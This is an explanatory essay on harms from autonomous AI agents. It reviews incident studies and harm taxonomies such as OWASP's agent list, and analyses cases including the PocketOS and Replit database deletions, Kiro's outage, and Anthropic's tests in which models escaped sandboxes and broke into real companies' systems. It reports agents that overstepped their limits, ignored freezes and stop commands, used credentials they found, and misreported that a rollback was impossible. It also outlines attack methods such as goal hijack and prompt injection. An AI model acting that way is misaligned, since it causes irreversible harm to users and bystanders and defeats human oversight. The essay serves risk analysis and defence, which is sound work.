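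Errors are seldom independent, and correlation affects the two results differently. Suppose 99 runs in 100 are flawless and every step of the hundredth is wrong. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but 99% of the runs now contain no error. Correlation does not change an average, so the expected number of irreversible mistakes stays at 80 per million actions, but the mistakes can cluster. With independent errors, most batches of a million actions would contain between 60 and 100. If a shared fault that spoiled one batch in a hundred caused all the errors instead, that batch would contain 8,000 and the other 99 would contain none.

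One error can also make the next more likely. Wang and colleagues report that in repeated runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, the chance that a tool call strayed from the usual path was 22.7 percentage points higher when the previous call had strayed.

Self-correction has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing the error, about six in ten survive. These rates are illustrative, but the example shows that the 37% is a baseline rather than a forecast.

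How well agents recover from mistakes in practice is disputed. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The results fitted well with the assumption that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under this assumption, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

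METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes but still far from dependable. The longest tasks they completed 80% of the time were a sixth to a quarter as long as the longest they completed half the time. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, they would be about a third as long. In 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

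*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%, the average risk in the first minute is 5.5%. After twenty minutes the average has dropped to about 2.2% because most of the runs that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, although the risk within each task is constant. Zhao therefore compared repeated runs of the same tasks. For five leading models in one release of METR's data, the results suggested either that the failure rate rises during a task or that human working time is a loose measure of difficulty. In another release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

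Agents miss chances to correct themselves. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample excludes runs that an agent rescued, it cannot show how often recovery works.

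Recovery also cannot take back a payment, and a botched attempt may send a second one. In 56–74% of episodes in LIMBO, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, leading models repeated a write (an instruction to change stored data) that was still in progress or had arrived twice. Giving every write a unique key, a standard software technique, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary engineering, though such techniques help only if people use them.

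### Evidence from 695 incidents

Calculations and tests cannot show what goes wrong in public use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 reported incidents to see how failures change as agents gain autonomy. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, began with two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the collections' own "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

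They checked each candidate against news reports and excluded 255: 135 did not involve a real agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. Two researchers independently screened 50 candidates and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). In a sample of 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed about 230 cases overall. All 23 fitted the existing categories.

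A case counted as low-autonomy (453 cases) if the user took part in each contribution the agent made, and as high-autonomy (242 cases) if the agent led while the user delegated, approved or observed. To develop the failure modes, two researchers described what had broken down in 200 random cases, grouped the descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They then coded 139 cases independently and divided the rest between them. Their agreement on the 139 cases, measured by kappa, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the twelve failure modes. One incident can involve several modes.

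| Failure mode | Low | High | How its form changes as autonomy rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| *During interaction* | | | |
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | From false claims about itself to doubt about whose authority it has |
| Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | From one misattributed text to a chain of sources nobody saw |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | From one hidden action to long stretches of background work |
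| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | From ignored corrections to ignored limits set in advance |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | From unrequested content to unrequested actions |
| *When wrong* | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | From an error in a finished output to one that later steps build on |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | From instant publication to actions that finish before anyone can react |
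| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | From a chatbot that persists after objections to a process that runs on after a stop command |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | From a false statement that keeps returning to an action nobody can undo |
| *Over time* | | | |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | From unwanted adaptation to decisions that stray from the goal |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | From access that lasts too long to decisions under someone else's authority |
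| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 49 | 5 | From emotional attachment to neglected supervision |

All twelve modes occur at both levels of autonomy, and boundary violations make up 38% of the cases at each. The sharpest contrast is in "no timely intervention", where people can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it. This mode appears in 22% of the high-autonomy cases and 1% of the others.

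Both results are weaker than they look. The researchers themselves attribute the presence of all twelve modes at both levels to the taxonomy, which they built from mostly low-autonomy cases. The difference in timely intervention follows partly from the definitions, since a user who takes part in every contribution usually has a chance to object. Most of the high-autonomy cases also came later, and journalists chose which failures became public. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about how common any mode is in actual use.

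Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department contained invented references, which an academic outside the firm noticed after publication. An agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check that admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps were released with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The second failure spread further, but a competent reviewer could have found it in the code, so some harms lie in a single output even when the system is highly autonomous.

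Others do not. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. Each permission was valid for the engineer, but the problem arose because the agent used them for a different job. Wang and colleagues conclude that how a company deploys an agent often shapes a failure more than the model's competence does. They propose, but have not run, a test that varies the deployment while keeping the model and task fixed.

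### The sense that survives

The evidence does not show that harms from agents are different in kind, if that means new types of loss. Agents have caused people to lose money, data and time, as clerks and older software did. Broad categories such as "failure goes undetected" would probably fit almost any technology, so their recurrence doesn't prove that nothing has changed. Still, nobody in this debate has identified a type of loss that only an agent can cause.

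It is easier to defend the narrower claim that reviewing outputs one by one cannot catch some harms, however careful the reviewer is, because the fault lies in how the actions follow from one another. Reading each letter more carefully would not have helped the applicant with the missing payslip. Someone would have had to follow the whole case, or the bank would have had to forbid the agent to close a file within a day of asking for a document. Such a harm is different in kind relative to the safeguard, because it requires a different type of check rather than more review of individual outputs.

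This difference can still emerge gradually, with no particular level of agency at which it begins. As the interval between human checks lengthens, a person reviewing the system's outputs can catch fewer of the possible harms.

On this reading, Mitchell and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want people to keep control and think that reading outputs is not enough. They differ over whether companies will apply the other controls without a firm limit on autonomy. The Kiro case shows that even a large, experienced company can fail to apply them, but a collection of failures cannot show how often the controls worked.

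## Ways of classifying the harms

The same event can be classified by its cause, its mechanism, what broke down or the damage done. When the loan agent closed a file an hour after asking for a payslip, the cause may have been its instruction to clear the day's applications. The mechanism was an agent carrying out that instruction in a way that harmed the applicant. The breakdown was that nobody followed the case as a whole, and the damage was a lost loan. Published schemes differ mainly in which of these they classify, so the same event can get quite different labels under two schemes even when the facts are not in dispute. An incident from April 2026 illustrates these differences.

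### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was Cursor, a commercial programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway.

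To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to send Railway commands. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete stored data. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later, the live database was gone, and the backups stored in the same volume were apparently gone too.

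Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane calls the reply a confession, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, since a model writes such an explanation afterwards and may simply produce a plausible story. The rule did exist in some form, since Crane says the agent's wording matches Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules.

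On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, but the firms had no record of these customers. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some of his newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment system was still billing them.

Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the outage lasted 30 hours and that PocketOS got its data back two days later. Railway had kept further copies off-site. According to Railway's account, given by Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable when they still existed.

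Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane, writing before the recovery, complained that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make this option obvious. Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab describes no way to limit a token to one kind of action, except in a system meant for outside apps. Even a narrower token for managing the live site's domains might therefore have been able to delete its data.

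### What each scheme sorts

The 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues groups harms partly by how they spread and partly by what people lose. Systemic harms pervade a society, and delayed harms appear some time after their cause. Both can result from decisions that are each trivial. One of the paper's examples is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

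Collective disempowerment is the loss of people's joint capacity to decide how their community is governed. It can take two forms, according to Chan and colleagues. People may hand over decisions such as tax policy to AI systems, all at once or gradually, until humans have no power left. Alternatively, power may become concentrated in a "coding elite" of developers, technology executives, investors and professors. Under harms yet to be identified, the researchers discuss two behaviours that could cause unforeseen harm: specification gaming, in which a system scores well without achieving the purpose behind the score, and the pursuit of instrumental subgoals such as money or access.

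Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, classified what other people had already classified. The March 2026 version of their database, which they maintain at MIT, holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They sort the risks by cause, using three questions:

- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause the risk, or did it arise between them?
- Intent: was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
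- Timing: does the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" answer for unclear cases. A second taxonomy sorts the same risks into seven domains, from discrimination to failures of AI systems, divided into 24 subdomains. The earlier frameworks covered an average of eight subdomains, and only 7% of the frameworks covered risks from many agents interacting.

Security specialists tend to sort mechanisms. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community known for its lists of software weaknesses, published a list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten categories:

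- Agent goal hijack: malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do.
- Tool misuse: the agent turns a legitimate tool to destructive use.
- Identity and privilege abuse: the agent uses credentials to go beyond its intended scope.
- Supply chain vulnerabilities: someone has tampered with a component that the agent loads.
- Unexpected code execution: instructions in ordinary language end in the running of dangerous code.
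- Memory and context poisoning: planted content changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards.
- Insecure communication between agents: forged messages misdirect a group of agents.
- Cascading failures: a false signal spreads through automated systems and grows in effect.
- Exploitation of human trust: a confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action.
- Rogue agents: the agent conceals things or acts on its own initiative against its users' wishes.

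Microsoft's list of failure modes for agents, from the same year, cites OWASP's earlier work on threats. The Carnegie Mellon study of 695 incidents instead sorts breakdowns between agents and the people around them into twelve failure modes.

*AgentDoG*, a January 2026 paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, separates three dimensions that other lists combine. A risk source is where the danger enters: the user's input, the agent's surroundings, an outside tool, or the agent's own reasoning. A failure mode is how the agent then goes wrong. The paper lists eleven failure modes, six in the agent's behaviour, such as acting without confirmation, and five in what it writes, such as disclosing private information. Real-world harm is what somebody suffers, and the paper lists ten types, including financial, physical, psychological and reputational harm.

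METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores incidents separately on overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions).

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and labels each one by the type of damage and the kind of people affected.

### One incident, seven labels

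The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* provides the MIT labels for the deletion at PocketOS, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) provides the damage labels. Software assigned both sets. The other placements are interpretations of each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Where PocketOS goes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
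| Chan and colleagues | Spread and delay of harm, loss of power, behaviours that may cause new harms | Harms yet to be identified, at most, because the agent sought access as a means to an end | Sudden damage to a few identifiable businesses |
| Slattery and colleagues, causes | Entity, intent, timing | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | The stored token and Railway's design |
| Slattery and colleagues, domains | Hazards and harms | Lack of capability or robustness | The access that turned a wrong guess into a deletion |
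| OWASP | Mechanisms | Identity and privilege abuse, tool misuse, arguably rogue agents | Who suffered and how badly |
| *AgentDoG* | Source, failure mode, harm | Internal failure, unconfirmed or over-privileged action, financial and system-integrity harm | Unsafe defaults in a tool that works as designed |
| METR | Overreach, deception | Overreach without evident deception | The damage |
| OECD | Damage and those affected | Economic or property harm and reputational harm, to business and consumers | How it happened |

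If the agent's explanation is true, it expected to delete only staging data, so the MIT label "unintentional" is correct as defined. But the agent did mean to delete something, and nobody had asked it to. Readers might picture a slip if they knew only the MIT label, or defiance if they knew only that the agent overreached.

Naming the AI as the cause is more doubtful, because PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and Railway's API carried out the agent's request for a deletion that looked irreversible. The category "Other", which covers risks that arise between people and AI, seems to fit better. Slattery and colleagues concede that assigning a risk to either people or AI is a simplification.

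The choice of subdomain is also debatable, since an engineer who focuses on the wrong guess will choose lack of capability, while one who focuses on the broken rule may prefer the subdomain for AI that acts against human goals. Automated labelling also produces more obvious mistakes. For example, the OECD's monitor lists real estate among the industries involved, probably because its summary describes PocketOS as a "rental management platform".

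Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to avoid looking for a single cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how the system sorts causes into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for an unsafe act, and the act itself. Applied to the PocketOS incident, it would suggest a different fix at each level. An investigator might classify Railway's decision to leave API deletions immediate as an organisational influence, the unsupervised access to a live token as unsafe supervision, the mismatched credentials as a precondition, and the delete command as the unsafe act.

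### How well the schemes work

A classification is easier to use if it sorts one kind of thing at a time. *AgentDoG* criticises flat lists for placing prompt injection, a source of risk, beside unauthorised access, a result. OWASP's list likewise mixes weaknesses, such as supply chain vulnerabilities, with attacks, such as goal hijack, and patterns of spread, such as cascading failures. A hijacked agent can also count as a rogue one because, as the security vendor PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains, the rogue category concerns how an agent behaves after it diverges, whatever the cause. The 2023 paper's groups are mixed too, though Chan and colleagues offered them as harms to anticipate, not as a complete system. MIT's causal questions do better than its domains, which place a lack of transparency, a hazard, alongside worse jobs, a harm.

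*AgentDoG* comes closest to keeping its units separate, but it does not do so consistently. The paper describes unauthorised access as a real-world harm in its introduction and as a form of agent behaviour a page later. This may only be loose drafting, but an intrusion is both something an agent does and something its victim suffers.

Even fewer classifications have clear boundaries between categories. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 agent-related events, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) allow several OWASP codes per record and acknowledge that the categories overlap. *AgentDoG*'s failure modes also overlap. The PocketOS deletion, for example, was an unconfirmed action, but it also involved flawed planning and arguably the improper use of a tool. The answers to each of MIT's causal questions are mutually exclusive by rule, but as a result Slattery and colleagues coded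 21% of risks as "other" for entity. They also have not tested whether people outside their team would assign the same labels to new risks.

Attackers get much of the attention in security research, but a scheme that covered only attacks would clearly miss many harms. In Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, 92 records describe failures that no adversary triggered. Of these, 87 caused harm, which is nearly half of all 184 records with realised harm. The proportion depends on which events became public and is little guide to how often agents fail in use.

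Although OWASP focuses on security, its list also covers harms that arise without an attacker. Tool misuse can result from an ambiguous prompt or excessive privileges, and privilege abuse includes the unintentional reuse of inherited credentials, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. As their example of a rogue agent, Sotiropoulos and colleagues use a 2025 deletion by an agent on the coding platform Replit, much like the one at PocketOS. *AgentDoG* covers such cases only coarsely. Six of its eight specific risk sources centre on malicious instructions or on malicious or compromised tools. Hallucination, bad reasoning, the wrong choice of tool and misalignment all share one label, so the source label doesn't distinguish an agent that misreads a date from one that wipes a database.

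Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know what could go wrong with it, which control would prevent that, and how bad the result would be. OWASP's list is the most useful for choosing controls. An engineer at PocketOS who had read it beforehand would have had reason to check which credentials the agent could access. The category "lack of capability" suggests few remedies besides buying a better model, and Crane was already paying for the one he considered best.

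MIT's 24 subdomains work better as a checklist, which is one use Slattery and colleagues propose. For example, a bank listing possible harms might remember fraud but forget that some groups of customers could get worse service. But the taxonomy doesn't rate how likely or severe each risk is. The MIT AI Risk Repository has since added a tracker that rates the severity of real incidents across ten categories of harm. However, a language model assigns those ratings, based on reports that members of the public and experts choose to submit.

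*AgentDoG*'s dimensions allow 8 × 11 × 10 = 880 combinations, too many for a deployer to go through one by one. They suit diagnosis after the event, which is what the Shanghai laboratory built them for. It trained small models to examine the full record of an agent's actions and identify what went wrong.

A deployer also needs to know whether a harm is realised or only demonstrated, which OWASP's examples do not make clear. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of their examples that "these are not theoretical risks". One example is EchoLeak, a hidden instruction that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak as demonstrated harm only, because nobody had documented a loss to any customer.

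A company could sensibly use OWASP's list to choose controls and a separate list of types of damage, such as the ten in *AgentDoG*, to judge what harm could result, because no single scheme works well for both.

### Who is hurt, and who can undo it

None of the schemes in the table records whether the damage is reversible, but *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) does. It sorts at least 66 types of harm into eleven categories and treats reversibility, duration and the kind of victim as separate attributes that can make any of those harms more or less serious.

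The PocketOS incident supports their decision to keep reversibility separate from the type of harm. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel, but the API gave no time to cancel until Railway changed it that week. Whether the deletion could be cancelled therefore depended on whether the agent used the dashboard or the API. Crane could also restore much less from an old backup on Saturday than Railway could restore soon afterwards, and recovering the data did not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. An investigator would do best to record who could undo each effect, and how quickly, instead of marking the whole incident reversible or irreversible.

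A classification should also record the victim's relation to the agent. PocketOS chose to use the agent, set its rules and stood to gain from its work. The rental firms chose PocketOS and, by Crane's account, had no idea that such a failure was possible. The people at the rental counters had chosen neither PocketOS nor the agent. The OECD's label "business" covers both PocketOS and the rental firms, although only PocketOS could have restricted the agent. Khan and Prithula sort victims by kind, from individuals to ecosystems, which also misses the difference, since a deployer and an uninvolved bystander may both be companies.

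Who bears the harm matters because a deployer can accept a risk to itself in return for a benefit, but cannot accept one on a stranger's behalf. A coding agent that might delete other people's bookings therefore poses a very different risk from one that might delete its owner's unfinished project, even if the chance of error is the same.

Both are better recorded as extra fields than built into new categories. Every new dimension multiplies the combinations and leaves more blanks, because news reports seldom include details of who could have reversed what. This is less of a problem with extra fields in each record, where an investigator can write "unknown".

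### A division by mechanism

The division used from here on is by mechanism, because the mechanism usually does most to determine which safeguard would help. It has six parts:

- Overreach, in which an agent goes beyond what the person who delegated the task had authorised, sometimes with effects that nobody can undo.
- Specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the task.
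- The pursuit of access, resources or continued operation as instrumental subgoals.
- Misuse by an agent's own user, and hijacking by a third party.
- Interaction among many agents, which can do damage even if each behaves acceptably alone.
- Slow accumulation, in which many small decisions change people's preferences, erode their skills or weaken their control.

These groups overlap. A hijacked agent usually overreaches as well, and an agent may seek extra access to game a test. A recommender that raises its viewing figures by gradually changing people's tastes is both gaming its measure and causing slow harm. The last two groups also break the rule that a classification should sort one kind of thing, since they describe the number of agents and the passage of time more than anything a single agent does.

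The PocketOS incident belongs to two groups, because the agent searched for a token as a means to an end. It fits best under overreach, because the agent sought the token only to carry out a deletion it had no authority to make, and a confirmation step outside the agent's control could have stopped that deletion wherever the token came from.

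## Acting beyond the request and doing what cannot be undone

An agent overreaches when it exceeds the authority it was given, even if it gets the right result. Suppose the loan agent is missing one of an applicant's payslips, so it opens her current account at the same bank and works out her salary from the incoming payments. The figure is right and she gets her loan, so a bank that checks only results would not notice that the agent had no permission to look at the account.

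If the agent misreads a payslip, it has made a mistake, because reading payslips is its job. If it marks awkward files as withdrawn to empty its queue, it is gaming its specification, because the applicants still have no answer. If a branch manager tells it to look through a neighbour's account, the harm is misuse, because the agent is doing what its user wants. Mistakes and overreach can overlap, since an agent may slip while doing something it was allowed to do and cause damage far outside its task.

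An engineer can look up an agent's permissions, but whether an action is authorised depends on what the person delegating the task meant. In their Carnegie Mellon study of 695 incidents, Wang and colleagues define a boundary violation by what the user understood they had delegated, and two users might give the same instruction but understand it differently. A workable test is whether the person would have agreed if the agent had asked first, though it can't settle cases where the person has no view.

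### From a small request to a large loss

Overreach often begins when a user gives an agent a goal without stating its limits. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He had left out "but don't buy them" because a human assistant would hardly have needed that instruction.

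An agent that interprets its task loosely can do more damage when it has broad permissions. In mid-December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, failed in mainland China. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

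Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards, which fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' description of Kiro bypassing a two-person sign-off that was already required.

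Amazon is right that a role with narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whatever Kiro decided. But the broader permissions only made the deletion possible. If the Financial Times' sources are correct, Kiro chose to delete the environment, which few engineers would do as a first step in fixing a bug.

Users often try to close such gaps by telling the agent what not to do, but there may be no technical control that enforces the instruction. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent. He declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's account, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code and then deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

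Nothing in Replit's software enforced the freeze. The model received it as text in its input, along with the task and the results of its own queries, and produced its next command from all of these. SaaStr thinks the trigger was database queries that returned no results. The preview version of Lemkin's app also shared a database with the live version, though he had assumed it had its own.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", as Fortune (2025) reports. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The separation is the stronger fix because it works regardless of how the agent weighs its instructions. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

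Anthropic has measured how quickly a written limit on a model's actions can lose its effect. For an assessment published in September 2026, its researchers replayed the record of a security test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came last in the model's input, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and when three turns followed, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. The replays began near points where the model was already misbehaving, so they are a poor guide to how well it follows such limits in ordinary work.

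An agent can also ignore a stop command if the command is only text that it has to read and obey. Wang and colleagues describe an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for personal agents, that began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk and kept going despite repeated commands to stop. Cutting off its access to the mailbox would have stopped the deletion whether or not the agent obeyed.

Damage becomes permanent when an action also destroys the means of reversing it. Wang and colleagues also report that Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. The PocketOS deletion also seemed irreversible at first.

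Recovery also depends on someone knowing that it is possible. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have permanently lost a database that he could have restored in July.

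### Putting a price on side effects

Researchers who train agents by reward have long worried about side effects. A reward for tidying a room does not mention the vase on the table, so the agent loses nothing by breaking it, and no designer can list every vase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a general penalty instead. The agent pays for changing how well it could pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. In simplified form, the adjusted reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

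R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average over *i* of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the reward for the task, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Qᵢ is the value the agent could expect for another goal *i* if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as it could. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose an agent has to free some disk space. The designers choose two other goals, recovering an old photograph and building an old project, and rate the agent's ability to achieve each on a scale of 0 to 10.

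| Action | Task reward | Photograph | Old project | Average change | Adjusted reward if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear the cache | 8 | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Erase the partition | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the agent erases the partition because that frees the most space. With λ = 1, it clears the cache. If λ is 0.1, erasing scores 9 and clearing scores 7.95, so the agent erases the partition again. If λ is 20, clearing the cache scores −2, so the agent does nothing. The agent clears the cache for any λ between about 0.21 and 16, but a designer would not know that range beforehand.

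The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that acquired an administrator's password during a task would be penalized, because the password would help it achieve many other goals. Turner and colleagues found that, in small grid worlds, the method avoided side effects even when they generated the other goals at random.

The penalty is hard to apply to language-model agents. A program can calculate Q for every move in a small grid, but a coding agent chooses among an unlimited number of commands, and nobody can reliably estimate what could still be done in a company's systems after each one. Doing nothing is also an uncertain baseline, since stopping halfway through a database migration may do more damage than finishing it. Deployed models do not normally calculate a reward before each action, so developers would have to apply the penalty in training and hope that the caution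 carried over to deployment.

Even a perfect penalty formula would depend on the agent's beliefs. If the agent at PocketOS really believed that its deletion would affect only a test copy, it would have expected almost no penalty. Delayed deletion and backups under separate credentials make it possible to recover data even if the agent is wrong about what it is deleting.

### Tests without an attacker

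Anthropic has also tested how often models cross a boundary when no attacker is trying to redirect them. One set of tests simulated software engineering, data work and system administration tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 in 59%, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

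A second set used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The model could solve them only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%.

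These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor steered the scenarios and tried to elicit misbehaviour, and the tasks had no legitimate solution. In the capture-the-flag runs, the models did serious harm only after correctly concluding that some or all of the situation was fake. A model could therefore score well either because it was more careful or because it was slower to recognise a test.

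Training seems to explain part of the difference between models. Anthropic has built training tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and it rewards the model only for accepting failure. It had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but it released a model trained without them, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The released model was also penalised during training for asking unnecessary questions, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. Usability tests may favour overreach in general, because an agent that gives up annoys its user immediately, while the harm from one that never gives up may fall on somebody else.

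### When the simulation was real

Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. It had begun searching its records after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In each case the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the model access. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

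Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data and deleted a user account. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

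The third model, an unreleased research model, lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It searched for the target, broke into an outside system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. The model then entered a third party's system and read someone's personal information.

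Anthropic's view of the first three incidents changed over the summer. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It said the models had been given false information and had believed it, "arguably reasonably". By September, Anthropic thought it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when that could cause harm. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

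The July reading still has some merit, since Anthropic gave the models an attacking task, a false description of their surroundings and no limits. But Anthropic could not authorise a break-in at another company, so the models exceeded their authority whatever they believed.

False information about internet access also cannot explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model had internet access by design in that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Similar incidents were reported with other developers' models. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

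### What the models knew

METR's scale measures how far an agent *knowingly* exceeded its scope, which is difficult to determine for Mythos 5. During the run, the model clearly labelled the resulting evidence as real for only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the earlier part of the run seems to have biased how it read later outputs.

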